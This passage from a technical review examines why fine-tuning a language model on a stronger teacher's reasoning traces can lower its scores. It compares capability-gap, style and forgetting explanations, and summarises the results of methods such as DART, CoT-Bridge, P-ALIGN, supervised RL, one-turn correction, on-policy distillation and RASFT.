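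A student that copies a teacher who has no reason to hesitate doesn't learn when to hesitate, as in Gao's argument about better-informed demonstrators. The teacher and the student here have the same abilities and differ only in what they have seen.

### Drift away from a well-trained starting point

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can make it worse. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on its own answers to a broad set of chat requests, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The data contained no skill that the model lacked, no unfamiliar style and no new facts.

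On average, such training should do nothing. When the model p_θ generates the examples y itself, the expected push on its weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. But training uses small batches, in which some answers appear by chance more often than their probabilities predict. Thinking Machines suggests that these chance differences move the weights a little. After that, the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and the differences build up. The examples should also pull the model back towards its original state as it drifts, which would limit the damage. Lowering the learning rate over time stopped the decline, but the score did not return to its original level before training ended.

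The AI-control researchers, by contrast, found little or no harm when they trained students on their own Alpaca answers. The amount of training and the learning rate may account for the difference. Both are central to over-updating, which Kajitsuka and colleagues raised as a possible cause of the losses in their experiments. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* supports that explanation. A smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities after fine-tuning on a specialised task, with about equal performance on that task. Some loss remained in some cases, so the learning rate can't be the only cause.

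Learning new material can also displace old abilities, as hereme888 proposed for PEFT-Bench. When the Thinking Machines researchers trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was the model's own chat answers, IFEval fell only to 79%. After a further stage in which the original model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to chat requests, IFEval recovered to 83% and the score on company questions rose from 36% to 41%. These documents are hard for the model only in that they contain facts it has never seen.

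A fine-tuned model can forget things well outside the subject of its training data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that SFT on mathematics often lowered scores on tasks that involve no reasoning. SFT shifted the model's internal representations more than RL did and changed the probabilities of many tokens unrelated to mathematics. A missing mathematical skill would not by itself explain these losses.

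### What each explanation predicts

All of these causes can operate in the same training run. To isolate the effect of a missing skill, a researcher could vary the difficulty of the solutions while keeping their style the same. The student would reword two sets of correct solutions to the same problems, one with every calculation written out and one with several calculations combined into a single step. The researcher would then train one copy of the student on each set, with equal numbers of updates and tokens. Only the capability-gap account predicts that the combined steps will do more harm and that the extra errors will occur at those steps.

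The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. "The new approach" means the one in the training examples.

| Measurement | Missing skill | Unfamiliar style | Forgetting or over-updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, how often the student uses the new approach | Rises | Rises | Need not change |
| s, success with the new approach | Low, with errors at the steps the student can't do | Low, even where the student can do every step in its own style | May fall along with other abilities |
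| b, success with other approaches | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
| Brief training on the student's own chat answers | Restores the score, but the skill is still missing | Restores the score | Restores little of a lost ability that the chat answers don't exercise |
| Same style, harder steps | More harm | About the same harm | About the same harm if the updates are equal in number and size |
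| Same steps, less familiar style | About the same harm | More harm | More harm only if the updates become larger |

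## Fitting demonstrations to what the model can do

If fine-tuning harms a student because the traces assume skills it lacks, traces that suit the student better should prevent the harm. Earlier sections described some ways to improve the fit, such as mixing easy traces with hard ones, breaking a multiplication into smaller steps, replacing unknown facts with "I don't know", and self-distillation. The methods below either change the traces or replace copying with feedback. Each also tests the capability-gap account, because the account predicts which changes should help.

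### Keeping the steps that a student can follow

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, check how well a student can continue from each step of a trace. Their method, DART (Dynamic Adaptation of Reasoning Trajectories), works as follows:

1. Give the student the question and the trace up to and including step t, and have it finish the solution four times.
2. Score the step by the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer.
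3. Find where the score peaks and the first later step where it has dropped by more than a set amount. Cut the trace just before that step.
4. Have the student continue from the cut in its own way. Keep a continuation only if it reaches the correct answer, and drop the example if none does.
5. Fine-tune the student on the remaining steps and its own continuation, using the ordinary SFT loss.

The following table uses invented numbers. It shows how many of the four attempts succeed after each step of two six-step traces.

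| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In trace A, the score peaks at 0.75 after step 3 and drops to 0.25 after step 4. If the permitted drop is 0.3, DART keeps the first three steps and lets the student finish.

In trace B, step 4 gives the product of two ten-digit numbers without any working. The student always fails when it continues from before that step, because it has to find the product itself, and always succeeds once the product is given. The skipped calculation therefore raises the score. DART checks only for drops, so it keeps the whole trace, including the kind of step that ACCount37 warned about. DART measures whether a student can continue from a step, not whether it could have written the step.

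Wu and colleagues found that in real traces the average score rises at first, drops sharply, then recovers near the end, where the answer is close. They interpret the drop as the point where the steps exceed the student's ability. But long traces also contain mistaken approaches that the teacher later abandons, and a student that has to continue from the middle of a mistaken approach is less likely to succeed even if it could do every step.

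They tested DART on three Qwen2.5 students with two sets of long traces. One, LIMO, is small and carefully chosen. The other appears to be the QwQ-32B-Preview traces that Li, Yue and colleagues used to compare long and short reasoning. The table gives average scores on seven tests, in percent.

| Traces | Student | Before | Ordinary SFT | DART | Examples DART kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 0.5B | 27.9 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 202 of 817 |
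| LIMO | 1.5B | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 546 of 817 |
| LIMO | 3B | 50.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 621 of 817 |
| QwQ | 0.5B | 27.9 | 19.2 | 28.1 | 1,829 of 5,383 |
| QwQ | 1.5B | 44.4 | 33.7 | 44.6 | 3,922 of 5,383 |
| QwQ | 3B | 50.4 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 4,100 of 5,383 |

Ordinary SFT on the QwQ traces lowered the students' scores by 7 to 11 points. DART prevented that loss but raised scores only 0.2 to 1.1 points above the starting baseline.

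When Wu and colleagues trained on the cut QwQ traces without letting the student finish them, the 1.5B student scored 32.8% and the 3B student 41.1%, slightly less than with ordinary SFT. This is evidence against the later steps being the main problem, although training on traces that stop before the answer may itself hurt performance.

Wu and colleagues also had to remove continuations in which the student kept repeating itself. With those left in, the 1.5B student scored 40.2%, still below its baseline. They did not try training the students on correct solutions the students had written without help. That comparison would show whether the expert's opening steps contributed anything.

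### Filling in skipped steps

A developer can write out what a trace omits instead of cutting the trace. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls missing reasoning between two steps a "thought leap". In one example, a solution to a dice problem uses the number 15 without explaining where it comes from.

The researchers took complete solutions, deleted up to three steps from most of them, and trained a 7B mathematics model, CoT-Bridge, to find the gaps and restore the missing steps. They ran it on two large collections of worked solutions, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, and fine-tuned two base models on the original and the expanded versions. As a control, they had a similar model add steps at random places. The table gives average scores on six tests.

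| Student | Training data | Original | Steps added at random | Steps added at gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaMathQA | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 52.9 | 53.5 | 56.3 |

CoT-Bridge makes the traces longer and adds text in its own style. The random additions in the control do the same, so CoT-Bridge's remaining advantage of 1.4 to 2.8 points probably comes from putting the steps where they were missing, as the capability-gap account predicts. The largest gain, from 43.9% to 49.7% for Llama on NuminaMath, is less convincing. Nearly half of it comes from the AMC test, which has only 40 problems, and random additions raised that score almost as much (by 13.8 points, compared with 15.6 for CoT-Bridge).

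The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, deleting steps from MetaMathQA solutions before training. The students learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, by up to 27.8% when the deletions were severe. The remaining text kept its style, so the experiment comes close to varying difficulty alone. But deleting steps can also make a solution incoherent, because it may refer to a quantity it never introduced. The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section avoids this problem by combining steps instead of deleting them.

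Even after training on the original versions of the two collections, both students scored higher than they had before training, when they were tested with four worked examples in the prompt. The difference was only half a point for Qwen on MetaMathQA.

### Giving only the opening of a trace

*Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents P-ALIGN, which also has the student finish the teacher's trace, but uses the student's own judgment of how much of the trace it needs. The method shows the student the first half and asks whether this is enough to solve the problem. If the student answers yes, the method tries a shorter opening, and otherwise a longer one. This binary search takes about seven questions per trace, compared with about 145 if the student judges the openings one sentence at a time. The student then completes the solution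 from the chosen opening, and P-ALIGN keeps the result if the answer is correct.

This search works properly only if a sufficient opening always stays sufficient when it is lengthened. The drops in DART's scores suggest that this is often false. The search also relies on the student's own judgment of whether it could solve the problem, whereas DART has the student try.

Liu, Wu and colleagues used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average single-try scores on four mathematics tests.

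| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Reference answers | 25.5 | 35.4 |
| Full traces | 36.0 | 48.3 |
| First 32 tokens of a trace | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| P-ALIGN | 39.6 | 51.1 |

Training on full traces didn't harm either student, so there was no damage for P-ALIGN to repair. Training on the reference answers harmed both, as training on bare answers did in the ten-example experiment by Yang, Huang and colleagues.

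P-ALIGN's lead over full traces is fragile. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of it comes from solving four more problems across two 30-problem AIME tests. More surprisingly, the first 32 tokens of a trace helped as much as the full trace. Those tokens hold little more than a sentence or two, which is too short to teach a long procedure, so the full traces must have taught these students little beyond a better way to start.

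The final P-ALIGN traces for Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 5,500 tokens, of which about 4,500 still came from the teacher, DeepSeek. Liu, Wu and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed share of every trace. Longer openings tended to help on AIME and hurt on the easier MATH problems. If traces did harm mainly by being too hard, one might expect longer openings to hurt most on AIME.

### Rewarding each step instead of copying it

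RL graded on the final answer gives no useful signal on problems that the student never solves, because the usual method compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, they all get the same score. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such problems, defined as those that the student solves in at most a small share *ε* of its attempts.

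Their method splits an expert's solution into its numbered steps and turns each step except the last into a separate exercise. The student sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes whatever reasoning it likes, and then commits to the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

Here |S₁| and |S₂| are the lengths of the two steps, and M is the total length of the passages they share in the same order. Identical steps score 1, and a response in the wrong format scores −1. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before the step, so the student can keep its own style there.

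A step can resemble the expert's and still be wrong. Suppose the expert writes "347 × 6 = 2,082" and the student writes "347 × 6 = 2,092". If the comparison runs character by character, 14 of the 15 characters match and the wrong product scores 0.93. Like the SFT loss, the reward depends heavily on a step's form. The method ranks attempts against each other, so a correct product still places above a wrong one. But it also discards exercises on which all the attempts score about the same, which could remove those that teach the calculation.

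Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1. SFT made the model perform worse than it had before training, and RL graded on final answers brought only marginal gains. Their own method did substantially better than both, and following it with ordinary RL gave the best results. The student could therefore learn something from the expert solutions, despite the SFT result. This counts against the strong reading of ACCount37's comment, in which the student cannot learn from such data. It fits a weaker reading, in which the student can learn a solution one step at a time but not by copying it all at once.

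### Correcting one turn of the student's own work

The clearest example of loss from imitating a stronger model comes from software agents, which are models that work through a "harness" of instructions, tools and automatic checks. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven business tasks, including payroll checks, website management and code refactoring. An automated search adapted the harness for each task to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which raised the model's average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 93.6% with the same harnesses, so it seemed a good model to imitate.

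Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on Gemini's successful runs and some of Qwen's own. Qwen's success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, with losses on all seven tasks. But when they repeated this with the original, plain harnesses, the success rate rose from 29.2% to 35.5%.

The change-of-habit formula from the first section, (a₁ − a₀)(q − r), can explain why the sign changes. Here r is the success rate of Qwen's old way of working, and q is the success rate of the way it copied from Gemini. With the adapted harness, r is 78% because the search built that harness around Qwen's habits. A new way of working is therefore likely to do worse. With the plain harness, r is only 29%, so even a clumsy imitation of Gemini can do better.

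In one payroll task, the fine-tuned model worked out the correct result but kept checking it. It displayed the same output 29 times and never submitted an answer in 78 steps, while the original model had finished in 14 to 20. Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen copied Gemini's planning without the competence to carry it out, which is very close to what ACCount37 described.

Their figures only partly support this. They used a language model to sort the failures by cause, and the share due to planning problems rose from 1.1% to 14.6% after training, while the share due to missing knowledge fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.5%. But there were many more failures after training. Judging by the average success rates, knowledge failures rose from about 10% to 16% of all runs, and planning failures from almost none to about 5%. Planning problems thus account for roughly a third of the 15-point drop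 in the average success rate.

Yu and colleagues' remedy starts from the student's own failed runs. An automated agent finds the turn where a run went wrong, and a stronger model rewrites only that turn. The training set had about 500 examples, including roughly 400 corrected runs and some that the student had completed unaided. As in DAgger, the expert responds to situations that the student got into, but unlike in DAgger, the later turns stay as the student wrote them, so they may not follow from the corrected turn.

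After this training Qwen scored 79.7%. The method avoided the 14.9-point loss from imitation, but its 1.7-point gain over the untrained model is small enough to be chance, given the variation between runs. Most of the gap to Gemini's 93.6% remained. Yu and colleagues did not train a student only on its own successful runs, a comparison that would have shown how much the corrections added.

### Where a teacher's feedback stops helping

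On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student writes a solution, and the teacher's probabilities provide a reward for each token x_t:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which teacher forcing never provides.

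This assumes that the teacher can correctly continue whatever the student has written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested this by having a 32B teacher finish solutions to AIME problems that a 1.5B student had begun. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer and the lower its confidence in the next token. Its confidence stayed much higher when it continued its own text. A curve fitted to the results fell most steeply after about 7,400 tokens of student text, or about 7,000 when the student had been trained with on-policy distillation.

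If the teacher gives all the likely next tokens about the same probability, its part of the reward hardly differs between them and can't steer the student. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that the student's existing habits then get stronger. The formula suggests instead that the student's probabilities would also become more even, because with such a teacher it rewards tokens to which the student gives low probability. Either way, the student gets no useful correction. DAgger's guarantee does not cover this case, because it relies on an expert that can act well in any situation the learner reaches.

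On-policy distillation still raised a 1.5B student's average on six mathematics and programming tests from 16.3% to 31.6%. Raising the limit on solution length during training helped only up to a point. The average on three AIME tests was 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000, though these differences are small for tests of 30 problems each.

Liu, Lou and colleagues added a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident, to keep the student's text within the range where the teacher can help. The average rose to 39.3% at 39,000 tokens but fell to 33.9% at 3,000. When they made this reward ten times as strong, the student learned to write repetitive text, which the teacher predicts confidently but which doesn't solve the problems.

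### More weight on demonstrations where the student fails

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, seem to recommend the opposite of avoiding hard data. Their method has the student try a problem several times and uses its success rate, ζ, to set the weight of the expert's solution:

$$W = W_{\min} + (1 - \zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min})$$

The worse the student does on a problem, the more weight the expert's solution gets. The method adds the student's own correct solutions to the training data with a fixed weight, then scales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each problem. Every problem therefore has the same total weight. If the student always fails a problem, all of that weight goes to the expert's solution, because there are no correct student solutions.

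RASFT also multiplies the loss on each token by p, the probability that the student gives it. Although RASFT relies on demonstrations for hard problems, this factor plays down the tokens in them that the student predicts least well. In the 200-token illustration from the second section, it lowers the unknown digits' total training push from 14.4 to 1.4 and hardly changes the total from the other tokens.

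The table shows how much each part contributes for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as an average over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 13.5 |
| RASFT without the token factor | 14.4 |
| SFT with the token factor only | 24.2 |
| RASFT with equal weights for expert and student solutions | 25.5 |
| RASFT | 27.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the token factor, which other researchers had already proposed. The rule that gives demonstrations more weight on hard problems adds 2.2 points. This contribution is uncertain because the score changed by similar amounts when Miao and colleagues varied the number of tries per problem, from 29.3% with five tries to 26.4% with nine.

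The success of the token factor fits the capability-gap account, since the factor gives less weight to tokens the student can't produce. It fits the style explanation equally well, because words such as "perhaps" and "wait" are also hard to predict. Ye and colleagues, however, improved tool use by doing the opposite and giving more weight to the harder tokens. The tests may also have favoured the factor, because they sampled answers according to the model's own probabilities. The factor strengthens tokens that are already likely, so stray tokens are sampled less often.

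RASFT and the other methods all use some of the student's own text for problems it can solve, but they differ on problems it can't solve even with help. DART drops these problems, which removed about two thirds of the QwQ examples for the 0.5B student, while RASFT trains on the expert's solution. Keeping them is better if the student can learn the missing step from the available examples, because they are the material it most needs. Otherwise, training on them teaches it to attempt the step but not to do it correctly. Neither study compared keeping and dropping the same unsolved problems.

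### Telling the causes apart

A gain from one of these methods rarely identifies what was wrong with ordinary SFT, because the methods change several things at once.

| Method | Difficulty | Style | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Cuts the trace where the score drops | Student writes the ending | Drops between a quarter and three quarters of the examples |
| Filling in steps | Splits large steps | Adds text by another model | Makes traces longer |
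| P-ALIGN | Cuts the trace once the student judges it sufficient | Student writes the ending | Shortens traces by about 40% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | Asks for one step at a time | Student reasons in its own way | Replaces SFT updates with RL updates |
| One-turn correction | Adds expert help only where a run failed | Student writes nearly everything | Uses only about 500 examples |
| RASFT | Uses only demonstrations where the student fails | Adds the student's own solutions elsewhere | Makes smaller updates on improbable tokens |

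Two of the studies disagree, which shows how much training settings can matter. Deng and colleagues found that SFT on s1K-1.1 left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below its baseline. Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on full traces from the same dataset, and its average score rose by 4 points. The first team trained for up to 30 epochs, and the second trained for three with LoRA. Their tests also differed, though both included AIME. The model lacked the same skills in both studies, so missing skills alone can't explain why only one found harm.

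The random-insertion control in *Mind the Gap* is the best attempt to isolate difficulty, and by that measure the missing steps account for a gain of one to three points. That gain is much smaller than the 7 to 11 points that Wu and colleagues' student models lost after ordinary SFT on QwQ's long traces, though the two studies used different students and data.

These studies also provide little evidence of whether a student acquired the skill it lacked. Most report only final scores, which can recover when a student goes back to its old method. Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring a skill directly. One of their harness instructions was a recipe for a multi-step calculation. Imitation raised the share of runs in which Qwen used the recipe from 30.8% to 76.1%, but Qwen's overall success fell. They did not report how often it got the calculation right.
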